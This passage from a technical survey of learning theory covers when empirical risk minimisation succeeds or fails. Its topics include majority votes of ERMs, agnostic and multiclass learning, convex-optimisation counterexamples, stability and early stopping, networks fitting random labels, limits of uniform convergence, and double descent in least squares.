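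We sort the inputs into groups, where group $i$ contains those with $p_x$ between $2^{-i}$ and $2^{-i+1}$. A group with high probability also gets many training examples, so the usual ERM bound, applied within the group, implies that the error there is small. This limits the probability of group $i$ to about $i\,2^i d/n$. Multiplying this limit by $p_x$ gives contributions to the error of one ERM that do not shrink from one group to the next, whereas multiplying it by $p_x^2$ gives contributions of about $i\,2^{-i} d/n$, which add up to a constant times $d/n$.

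This bounds the error averaged over training sets. For a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$, Aden-Ali and colleagues could only prove a bound with an extra factor of order $\log\log$, and they conjectured that it was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture in June 2026. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the vote is at most

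$$10^7\,\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The constant is so large that the bound stays above 1 until there are about 40 million examples, even for VC dimension 1 and 95% confidence. The theorem gives the rate at which the error scales, but it can't be used to estimate how much data a user needs.

Using separate thirds of the data matters for this result. Simon had proposed a vote among three ERMs trained on the first third of the data, the first two thirds, and all of it. This gives the second and third ERMs more data than separate thirds would, but Aden-Ali and colleagues built a class and an ERM for which the first two voters make the same mistakes so often that the error again includes a factor of $\log\log(n/d)$.

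### When no model in the class is perfect

In the agnostic case, ERM has an excess risk of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, and no learner, proper or improper, can guarantee a better order over all distributions. The hardest distributions are ones on which even the best model in the class makes many errors, though. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, asked what happens when that model's error rate, $\tau$, is small. Leaving out constants and the dependence on $\delta$, the two bounds on excess risk are:

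$$\text{ERM:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{\tau d \ln(1/\tau)}{n}} + \frac{d\ln(n/d)}{n}, \qquad \text{any learner:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{\tau d}{n}} + \frac{d}{n}.$$

The extra factor of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\tau)}$ is provably unavoidable for proper learners, except when $\tau$ is very small or close to 1/2. At $\tau = 1\%$ the factor is about 2.1, which corresponds to about 4.6 times as many examples for the same excess risk.

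Their improper learner avoids the factor by looking for two models that are both close to the best but disagree with each other. Suppose each has an error of 10% and they disagree on 4% of inputs. With two possible labels, exactly one model is wrong wherever they disagree. Their errors add up to 20%, and the disagreements account for 4% of inputs. The remaining 16% counts each shared error twice, so both models are wrong on 8% of inputs. On the 96% where they agree, the error rate is therefore 8/96, or 8.3%, which makes the remaining problem easier than the original. The learner sets the disagreements aside and repeats the search on the rest. It then trains one ERM for the inputs on which every pair agrees and another for the inputs on which some pair disagrees. If all the near-best models make nearly the same predictions, their differences in error are easy to estimate, and plain ERM already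 does better than its general bound.

This learner still had a factor of $\ln^5(n/d)$ in the term that matters when $\tau$ is close to zero. In August 2026, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy removed this factor in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, using a different construction that matches the lower bound for every $\tau$ up to a constant in the hundreds of millions.

A proper learner is sometimes enough to remove the logarithmic factor. In *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) studied problems in which the best possible classifier belongs to the class and inputs with nearly even odds between the two labels are rare. The standard bound for ERM in this setting, from 2006, also has a logarithmic factor. Their proper learner, whose bound lacks this factor, divides the inputs into regions by how noisy the labels appear to be and controls the error in each region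 separately. The constant in their bound depends on the noise, and the bound holds only once $n$ is large enough.

### Learning curves for a fixed distribution

All these worst cases let the distribution change with the amount of data. The single-point problem that is hardest for $n$ examples has about $n/\ln n$ points, so the hardest problem grows with the sample. A user normally has one distribution and collects more data from it. If the domain stays fixed at 1,000 points, the expected error of even the badly behaved ERM eventually falls exponentially, because the probability that some point is still missing from the sample also falls exponentially.

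Hanneke and Xu worked out how fast the expected error of ERM falls as the number of examples grows, for a fixed distribution in the realisable case. They let the constants depend on the distribution and assume that ERM breaks ties in the worst possible way. For any class with at least three functions, the slowest rate across distributions takes one of four forms.

- *Exponential.* This holds for every finite class. A function with error $r > 0$ fits $n$ examples with probability $(1-r)^n$, and there are only finitely many such functions to rule out.
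- *$1/n$.* Take thresholds on the whole numbers, which predict 1 from some number onwards. Let the number $t$ occur with probability $2^{-t}$ and let every label be 0. A bad ERM puts the threshold just above the largest number it has seen. That number is typically around $\log_2 n$, so the error is about $1/n$.
- *$\log(n)/n$.* Take single-point functions on the whole numbers. One fixed distribution can contain infinitely many blocks of points, each a larger and rarer version of the 1,000-point problem. Whenever $n$ reaches the right size for the next block, the error is again about $\log(n)/n$.
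- *Arbitrarily slow.* Take blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16, … points and functions that are 1 on at least half of one block and 0 elsewhere. If every label is 0, a bad ERM can claim half of any block of which it has seen no more than half. For any rate of decline, however slow, some choice of block probabilities keeps its error above that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. This form occurs exactly when the VC dimension is infinite.

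In the last three examples, the true function is 0 everywhere and is not in the class. The problems still count as realisable because the class contains functions with error arbitrarily close to zero.

Another learner is exponentially faster on all three of these classes. One such learner predicts 1 only where every function in the class that fits the data does, and 0 everywhere else. If the true function is 0 everywhere, this learner is right from the start. If the true function is 1 only at a single point, which occurs with probability $p$, the learner is wrong only until that point appears in the data. The probability that it hasn't appeared after $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. Similar reasoning covers the thresholds and the blocks.

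| Class | ERM, ties broken badly | Best learner |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite class (three or more functions) | exponential | exponential |
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | $1/n$ | exponential |
| Single points among the whole numbers | $\log(n)/n$ | exponential |
| At least half of one block | arbitrarily slow | exponential |
| Thresholds on the real line | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |

ERM can also be as fast as any learner on an infinite class, as the last row shows. Hanneke and Xu analyse the worst tie-breaking, so the gaps in the table do not apply to every ERM. They leave the rates of the best tie-breaking as an open problem.

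In the agnostic case, Hanneke and Xu (2025) showed in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* that the excess risk of ERM can fall in three ways instead of four. It falls exponentially for finite classes, faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ (though possibly only just) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slowly for classes of infinite VC dimension. According to *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026), the excess risk of the best possible learners can also fall in a fourth way, almost exponentially as $e^{-o(n)}$, on some infinite classes. ERM that breaks ties badly reaches that speed only on finite classes.

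## Learnable problems on which minimising the training loss fails

For two-way classification, any ERM rule can learn every learnable class, and a bad choice of rule increases the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor. This is no longer true when there are many possible labels, or when the loss can be any convex function of the parameters. On some of these problems, one minimiser of the training loss is excellent and another is useless. On others, every minimiser is poor, even though a different method learns from few examples.

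### Two perfect fits with many labels

*Multiclass Learnability and the ERM Principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2014) describes a class of models in which a single label can reveal the whole model. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs. For every set $A$ of inputs, the class contains a model $f_A$ that gives the label "A" to the inputs in $A$ and a star to all others. There are $2^{1000} + 1$ possible labels, one for each set plus the star. Because the label "A" names the whole set, one example with that label identifies the model.

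Suppose that every training label is a star. The model for any set that contains none of the training inputs then has zero training loss. A good ERM returns the model for the empty set, which predicts a star everywhere. A bad ERM returns the model for the set of all inputs missing from the data. If the true model predicts a star everywhere and all 1,000 inputs are equally likely, the good ERM is right from the start. After training on 100 different inputs, the bad one is wrong on the other 900. Reducing its error to 5% requires 950 different inputs, which takes about 3,000 draws on average.

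The good ERM also works for any other true set $A$. It predicts stars everywhere until an input from $A$ appears among the examples, and then makes no errors. Its error can exceed $\varepsilon$ only if $A$ has probability above $\varepsilon$ and all $n$ examples miss it. The argument for thresholds on a line therefore also applies, and $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, this is 60 examples, however many inputs there are. The bad ERM needs on the order of $(|\mathcal{X}| + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples, and on an infinite domain no number is enough.

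The two ERMs differ in how many models they might return. If the true set is $A$, the good ERM returns either the all-star model or $f_A$, whatever the training set, so there is only one wrong model to rule out. When the true model is the all-star model, the bad ERM can return a different wrong model for every training set. Daniely and colleagues propose as a rough principle that a good ERM should have few possible outputs for each possible true model. One way to follow this principle is to predict only labels that have appeared in the training data.

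Two quantities extend the VC dimension to more than two labels. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which we can fix two different labels per input and, for every way of choosing between them, find a model that outputs the chosen labels. The graph dimension is defined similarly, but we fix only one label per input and need a model for every pattern of matches and mismatches with those labels. In this example the Natarajan dimension is 1 and the graph dimension is 1,000. The Natarajan dimension gives a lower limit on the number of examples that any learner needs, while the graph dimension determines how many the worst ERM needs. For $k$ labels the graph dimension is at most $4.67\log_2 k$ times the Natarajan dimension, or about 47 times for 1,000 labels. With two labels the dimensions are equal, so the problem does not arise.

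*Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) describes a class with no good ERM, contrary to a conjecture by Daniely and colleagues that every class has one. The class keeps only the models whose set contains exactly half the inputs, 500 out of 1,000, which excludes the all-star model. Suppose the true set is random and the data come only from outside it, so that every label is a star. After 100 different inputs, the true set could be any 500 of the remaining 900. An ERM must still return some set of 500 inputs, and its expected error is at least 44%. An improper learner can return the all-star model and make no errors. The good ERM for the full class, used here as an improper learner, still needs only 60 examples. The saving from improper learning grows in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas voting among ERMs saved a logarithmic factor in two-way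 classification. A version of the class with infinitely many inputs is learnable, but not by any ERM.

### Convex losses

In *stochastic convex optimisation*, a model is a vector $w$ of $d$ parameters with length at most 1. (From here on, $d$ no longer denotes the VC dimension.) Each example $z$ contributes a loss $f(w, z)$ that is convex and 1-Lipschitz in $w$. Convex means that a straight line between two points on the loss's graph never passes below the graph, so every local minimum is global. 1-Lipschitz means that moving $w$ by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $r$. The goal is to use $n$ examples to find a $w$ with low population risk $R(w) = \mathbb{E}[f(w,z)]$. Optimisers do not get stuck on such problems, so any failure must come from inferring low population risk from low training loss.

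Linear prediction with a convex loss is a special case. There the training loss converges uniformly at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the number of parameters, so every ERM works. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, in *Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that this does not extend to convex losses in general. In their counterexample, each example tosses a coin for every coordinate to decide whether it is visible ($\alpha_i = 1$) or hidden ($\alpha_i = 0$), and the loss is the length of the visible part of $w$:

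$$f(w, \alpha) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \alpha_i w_i^2}.$$

The best choice is $w = 0$, which always has zero loss. But with $n$ examples and $2^n$ coordinates, the chance that some coordinate is hidden in every example is above 63%. The vector with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere has zero training loss, but its population risk is 1/2 because the coordinate is visible in a new example half the time.

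The origin is also a minimiser here, and a better tie-breaking rule would choose it. To remove the tie, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added the term $0.01\sum_i 2^{-i}(w_i - 1)^2$, which pulls every coordinate slightly towards 1. With infinitely many coordinates, some are certain to be hidden in every training example, and the rest of the training loss does not counteract the pull on those. The minimiser is now unique and has length 1. On a new example, its visible part has an expected squared length of 1/2. Since a length of at most 1 is never smaller than its square, the minimiser's population risk is at least 1/2, whereas the origin's is at most 0.01.

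This construction needs about a million parameters for 20 examples. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the number to six per example. The reduction works because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at least $2^{d/6}$ directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart. With 600 parameters, that is $2^{100}$ directions. Each example picks a random half of them, and its loss is the larger of 1/2 and the largest component of $w$ along a picked direction. The origin always has a loss of 1/2, the lowest possible. A unit vector along one of the directions has a loss of 1 on examples that pick it and 1/2 on the rest. With up to 100 examples, there is a better than even chance that at least one direction goes unpicked by all of them. The unit vector along that direction then minimises the training loss exactly, but has a population risk of 3/4.

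Feldman also gives a version with smooth losses, where the excess risk is at least 1/128, and one with losses that a computer can evaluate quickly. If the losses are convex and bounded but can be arbitrarily steep, ERM can fail with only two parameters, for any number of examples.

### How many examples the worst ERM needs

Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved an upper bound that matches Feldman's lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Together they put the worst-case excess risk of ERM at about

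$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

*The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) lists three methods that need far fewer examples: SGD, a stable form of gradient descent, and ERM with a penalty on large parameters (regularised ERM). Their excess risk is of order $1/\sqrt n$, without any dependence on $d$. The difference is large for a model with a million parameters and a target excess risk of 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms:

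| Requirement | Examples needed | For $d$ = 1,000,000 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 10 billion |
| Every ERM succeeds | $d/\varepsilon + 1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 million |
| SGD or regularised ERM succeeds | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 |

Even the worst ERM needs far fewer examples than uniform convergence does. Carmon and colleagues explain this by comparing two coin problems. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ from one with probability $1/2 - \varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses, but if the probabilities are $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$, it takes only about $1/\varepsilon$. A convex loss never falls below its tangent at the best model, so its height above the tangent is never negative, and for a bad model the average height is well above zero. The height therefore behaves like the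 second kind of coin. The tangent is linear, and the sample estimates it to within about $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension.

A single pass of SGD avoids the factor $d$ because every example is new when SGD reaches it. The parameters $w_i$ before step $i$ depend only on earlier examples, so their loss on example $i$ is an unbiased estimate of $R(w_i)$. By a theorem of Zinkevich, the average of these losses exceeds the average loss of the best fixed $w$ by at most a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. By convexity, the average of all the $w_i$ has a population risk no higher than the average of their risks, so its excess risk is also at most of order $1/\sqrt n$.

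### A problem on which every minimiser is bad

In Feldman's problem the origin is a minimiser that generalises well, so the failure depends on how ERM breaks ties. Feldman asked whether a unique minimiser could generalise poorly without a huge number of parameters. Burla and Livni showed that it can in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (February 2026). For any number $n$ of examples, they construct a problem with $6n$ parameters on which, with probability at least 1/2, the training loss has a single minimiser whose excess risk is above a positive constant independent of $n$. The same lower bound on excess risk holds for every solution whose training loss is within order $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum.

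With 100 training examples, the construction has 200 possible examples, all equally likely, so the training set never contains more than half of them. It has 600 parameters, of which 200 form a "message" and 400 a "code". The loss has three main parts:

1. A version of Feldman's loss applies to the code. For every training set there is a bad direction that looks optimal on the examples in the set but has extra loss on all the others.
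2. A linear term shifts the message in a different way for each example. At the minimum, the message therefore records which examples were in the training set.
3. A term that links the two blocks pulls the code towards the bad direction for the training set that the message records.

Small quadratic penalties make the minimiser unique. Adding random noise to Feldman's loss would have been a simpler way to move the minimiser away from the origin, but it would not have moved it reliably in a bad direction. Which direction is bad depends on the training set, and the average of linear noise terms stays close to its expectation in all directions at once. The hard part was finding a convex link, for which Burla and Livni use a maximum of linear functions, one for each set that the message could record.

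The constant is very small. With the proof's settings, the guaranteed excess risk is below 0.00015, for losses that can vary by as much as 2. A bound of $1/\sqrt n$ falls below that only after tens of millions of examples. The theorem matters because it shows how the error scales. More examples need not help ERM if the number of parameters grows with them.

With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, on some learnable problems every solution within about 0.000001 of the minimum training loss generalises badly. Every learnable problem, however, has some solution within about 0.01 of the minimum that generalises well. Nobody knows whether all solutions can also fail on some problem at a tolerance between these two.

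### Stability

Regularised ERM succeeds on these problems because it is *stable*. A learning rule is stable with rate $\beta$ if replacing one training example changes the returned model's loss on any possible example by at most $\beta$. (There are several definitions, and this is one of the stronger ones.)

Stability limits the expected generalisation gap. Let $w$ be the model trained on $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, and let $w^{(i)}$ be the model trained after replacing $z_i$ with a fresh example. Since $w^{(i)}$ was not trained on $z_i$, its expected loss on $z_i$ is the expected population risk. The expected loss of $w$ on $z_i$, averaged over $i$, is the expected training loss. Stability keeps the two models' losses on $z_i$ within $\beta$ of each other, so the expected generalisation gap is at most $\beta$, whatever the size of the class.

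A quadratic penalty makes ERM stable. Regularised ERM minimises

$$G(w) = \hat R_n(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $\hat w$ be the minimiser, and let $w'$ be the minimiser after we replace one example. Suppose the losses are $L$-Lipschitz, so that moving $w$ by a distance $r$ changes them by at most $Lr$. Then

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w' - \hat w\|^2 \;\le\; G(w') - G(\hat w) \;\le\; \frac{2L}{n}\|w' - \hat w\|.$$

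The left inequality holds because the penalty makes $G$ strongly convex, which means that it rises at least as fast as a parabola as we move away from its minimum. The right one holds because $w'$ is at least as good as $\hat w$ on the new objective, which differs from $G$ only in two losses, each with weight $1/n$. Dividing by the distance gives $\|w' - \hat w\| \le 4L/(\lambda n)$, so the loss on any example changes by at most

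$$\frac{4L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) derives this bound, following an argument by Bousquet and Elisseeff. A strong penalty gives a small gap but moves the minimiser away from the best fit, which raises the risk by at most $\lambda/2$. For $L = 1$, the two terms are equal at $\lambda = \sqrt{8/n}$, and the expected excess risk is then at most $\sqrt{8/n}$. With 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.028, regardless of the number of parameters.

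Burla and Livni's loss is also strongly convex, but only with $\lambda = n^{-3/2}$, so the bound on the gap is of order $\sqrt n$, too large to be useful.

The penalty in structural risk minimisation works by favouring small classes, but the quadratic penalty works differently here. In the problem with hidden coordinates, uniform convergence fails even among very short vectors. A fixed limit on length cannot replace the penalty either, because the best vector has length 0 for some distributions and length 1 for others. The kind of penalty also matters, since Feldman proved that ERM can still fail with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the parameters and is not strongly convex.

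Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a problem with a bounded loss, convex or not, is learnable exactly when some stable rule has a training loss that approaches the minimum as the number of examples grows. Any such learnable problem can therefore be learned by a rule that nearly minimises the training loss, though the rule may have to accept a slightly higher loss than the minimum to be stable.

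### Stopping before the minimum

Gradient descent can achieve the same trade by stopping early. Suppose it starts at the origin, takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$, returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it, and outputs the average of its steps. Its training loss is then within order $\eta + 1/(\eta T)$ of the minimum. Replacing one example changes the gradient of the training loss by at most $2/n$ at any point, which can push two runs apart by $2\eta/n$ per step. Bassily, Feldman, Guzmán and Talwar proved that the generalisation gap is at most of order

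$$\eta\sqrt T + \frac{\eta T}{n},$$

where the first term comes from kinks in the loss. More steps reduce the training loss but weaken this limit on the gap. With $T = n^2$ and $\eta = n^{-3/2}$, every term is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, and so is the excess risk. Early stopping helped in the weather example only by luck, whereas this guarantee holds for every convex problem with 1-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball.

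Earlier lower bounds had shown that gradient descent can overfit when $\eta\sqrt T$ is large. If the steps are small enough to avoid that, failure had been proved only for runs exponentially long in $n$. Burla and Livni show that much shorter runs can fail. Once $\eta T$ exceeds $\sqrt n$, there are problems on which the excess risk is at least of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{n^{3/2}}},\; 1\right\}.$$

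The table gives the orders of magnitude for 10,000 examples, without constants, for steps so small that only the product $\eta T$ matters.

| $\eta T$ | Training loss above its minimum | Upper limit on the gap | Worst-case excess risk, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100, so no limit | 1 |

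The best stopping point in the worst case is around $\eta T = 100$. Increasing $\eta T$ to 1,000 cuts the distance to the minimum training loss by a factor of ten but raises the worst-case excess risk. The upper and lower bounds differ for long runs, which Burla and Livni leave as an open problem. They also note that SGD can reach the optimal $1/\sqrt n$ rate without approximately minimising the training loss.

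### Worst cases and typical problems

Each of these lower bounds proves only that a difficult problem exists, not how common such problems are. The constructions are also unusual because the best model lies at or very near the origin, where gradient descent typically starts, so there is almost nothing useful to learn. In practice, training rarely starts with a nearly perfect model. Uniform convergence rules out such failures for linear predictors with a convex loss. Burla and Livni's lower bounds do not cover smooth losses.

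Burla and Livni acknowledge that their result does not describe every convex problem. They study worst cases because SGD, regularised ERM and suitably stopped gradient descent succeed on all convex problems of this kind, including the one on which every near-minimiser fails. A minimiser chosen at random would also fail on that problem, so a low training loss cannot explain why these methods succeed across all convex problems. Neural networks have losses that are not convex in the weights, so neither the failures nor the $1/\sqrt n$ guarantees apply to them directly.

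## Models that fit their training data perfectly

Neural networks often reach zero training error and still predict well on new data. The guarantees described so far rely on a small hypothesis class, a penalty or a stable learning rule, and large networks seem to generalise well without any of these.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained four networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again on the same images with the same SGD settings. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation. On the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

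| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

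On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a large network learned 95.2% of the labels when they were assigned at random. Random labels took longer to fit than true ones, but only by a small constant factor. Because random labels have no relation to the images, learning them doesn't help a network label new images. A proof that an optimiser reaches a low training loss may therefore provide no information about generalisation, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out.

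Even a fairly small network can fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues show that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The first layer projects the inputs onto a line at different points. Each point has a hidden unit that outputs zero until just before that point, then rises steadily. Only the first unit is active at the first point, so we can choose its output weight to produce the first label. We can then choose the second unit's weight to produce the second label without changing the first, and so on. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights.

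A uniform bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples is the same for true and random labels. On random labels the small Inception network had a gap of about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. On true labels the gap was 14 points, and the bound is useless there. Zhang and colleagues make the argument with the *Rademacher complexity* of a class, which measures how well its best model matches random signs:

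$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{s_1 h(x_1) + \cdots + s_n h(x_n)}{n}\Big],$$

where each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For two-way classifiers with outputs of ±1, the standard bound on the gap is the average of this quantity over training inputs, plus a small term. If some model in the class matches every pattern of signs, the complexity is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Uniform stability has the same problem, because its definition covers every possible training set, including those with random labels.

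Explicit regularisation does not explain the results either. Weight decay and random cropping raised the test accuracy of the small Inception network from 85.75% to 89.05%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where switching off all regularisation reduced test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%. Even so, the unregularised network did far better than guessing, which would give 0.1%.

### A bound on only the models that training finds

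SGD might reach only a small part of the class when the labels are real, and a uniform bound over that part could still be small. Many researchers have looked for such bounds, usually by limiting the size of the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how some of these bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, using SGD on one example at a time. With $n$ training examples, the test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$ because the norms in them grew with $n$. The bounds scaled better with larger batches.

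Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a linear problem on which no choice of class helps. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is $2yu$, where $y$ is the label (+1 or −1) and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise part has $D$ independent Gaussian coordinates with variance $32/D$, so its squared length is about 32. The learner starts from zero and takes a single gradient step, which adds up the training inputs after multiplying each by its label. The model's output times the true label is then a score that is positive when the prediction is right. With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, the scores are:

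| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, with a standard deviation of 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The model errs on fewer than one in 20,000 new examples, yet it is wrong on every reversed training example.

Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a fraction $\delta$ of training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every model. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, a random training set and its reversal both remain with probability at least 1/2. The model trained on the original has a population risk near 0 but an error of 1 on the reversed set, so the bound must be close to 1. This is true even if the class contains only models that training returns,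 all with tiny population risks.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions with radii of 1 and 1.1. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which produced a data set with the same distribution as the original. The network got all these points wrong, although its error on fresh points fell steadily with more training data.

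### Ways to rescue uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training error and population risk in both directions. The bound fails in a case where training error is high and population risk is low, which poses little danger to users. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, add that no such argument could rule out one-sided bounds. If a rule reliably returns models with low risk, those models form a class with a good one-sided bound. However, this does not explain why the rule works, and existing proof methods bound the gap in both directions.

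Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring uniform convergence only for models with zero training loss and a small norm. On the linear regression problem that they study, neither property is enough alone, but the combination is. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. With high probability, every linear model $w$ that fits the training data exactly and has length at most $B$ satisfies

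$$R(w) \le (1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}{n},$$

where $B$ is at least the length of the true coefficients and $\gamma$ shrinks as $n$ grows. The absence of a larger constant in front is important. No model can have a squared loss below the variance of the noise, so a bound that is twice too large could never show that an exact fit is close to the best possible.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the trained model with a surrogate. In linear regression, the surrogate is the model that the same learning rule would return if the training labels contained no noise. Uniform convergence holds for the surrogates, and a separate argument bounds the difference in risk between the surrogate and the trained model.

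These results show that uniform convergence can explain some exact fits to noisy data, but they mostly concern linear problems with Gaussian inputs. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still calls uniform-convergence bounds vacuous for deep networks at practical scale.

### Double descent in least squares

Suppose the output is a linear function of the features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and we fit $p$ features to $n$ examples by least squares. With fewer features than examples, there is normally one best fit, and it leaves some error. With more features than examples, infinitely many fits are exact. The usual choice is the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent also finds if it starts from zero. As $p$ increases, the population risk typically rises to a peak near $p = n$ and then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. Belkin and colleagues made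 it widely known in 2019, though *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back to at least 1989.

A single training example shows the cause. With one feature, the exact fit is $w = y/x$, so noise $\epsilon$ in the output changes the coefficient by $\epsilon/x$, which is enormous if $x$ is near zero. With $p$ features, the noise changes the smallest-norm fit by a vector of length $|\epsilon|/\|x\|$, and all $p$ features are unlikely to be near zero at once. With $n$ examples and $n$ features, there is almost always a direction in which the training inputs barely vary, and the only exact fit has to use it, even if that requires very large coefficients. Extra features make it possible to fit the noise with smaller coefficients.

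If the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the expected excess risk due to noise is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p-1} \;\;\text{for } p \le n-2, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 n}{p-n-1} \;\;\text{for } p \ge n+2.$$

When $p > n$, the smallest-norm fit also loses signal. It uses only the $n$ directions that the training inputs span, so on average it misses a fraction $1 - n/p$ of the squared length of the true coefficients. The table is for 100 examples, noise of variance 1, and an output that depends on ten of the features, whose squared coefficients sum to 1.

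| Features | From noise | From missed signal | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A model that always predicts zero also has an excess risk of 1. With 10,000 equal features, the noise adds almost no error, but the fitted model has learned almost nothing.

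The second descent can be much better when features differ in size. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) fits noisy samples of a curve with Legendre polynomials, which get smaller on average as their degree rises. A high-degree term therefore needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, so the smallest-norm fit uses low-degree terms where it can and high-degree terms mainly for the remaining noise. Below $p = n$, the test error depended heavily on the number of terms, but any sufficiently large number above it worked well.

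### When fitting the noise is harmless

Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler worked out in 2020 when the smallest-norm fit approaches the lowest possible risk. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \ldots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two quantities measure how many directions there effectively are after the first $k$:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

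If the remaining directions are $m$ equal ones, both quantities are $m$. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. As Negrea and colleagues summarise the result, the risk approaches the noise level if

$$\frac{r_0}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{k^*}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}} \to 0,$$

and the last two conditions are also necessary. Roughly, the inputs need a few strong directions and far more than $n$ weak ones of similar strength, whose total variance must not be too large.

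The problem that Zhou and colleagues study is an example. One version has 1,000 training examples, ten useful features of variance 1, and a million junk features whose variances add up to 30. If the constant is 1, the three ratios are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.001. With noise of variance 1 and squared coefficients adding up to 1, the exact fit has an excess risk of about 0.011, compared with 0.010 for least squares on the ten useful features alone. The junk parts of any two examples are nearly perpendicular, so the fit can absorb each example's noise in a separate direction, which barely affects predictions on new examples. The junk features have the same effect on the useful ones as a quadratic penalty on their coefficients.

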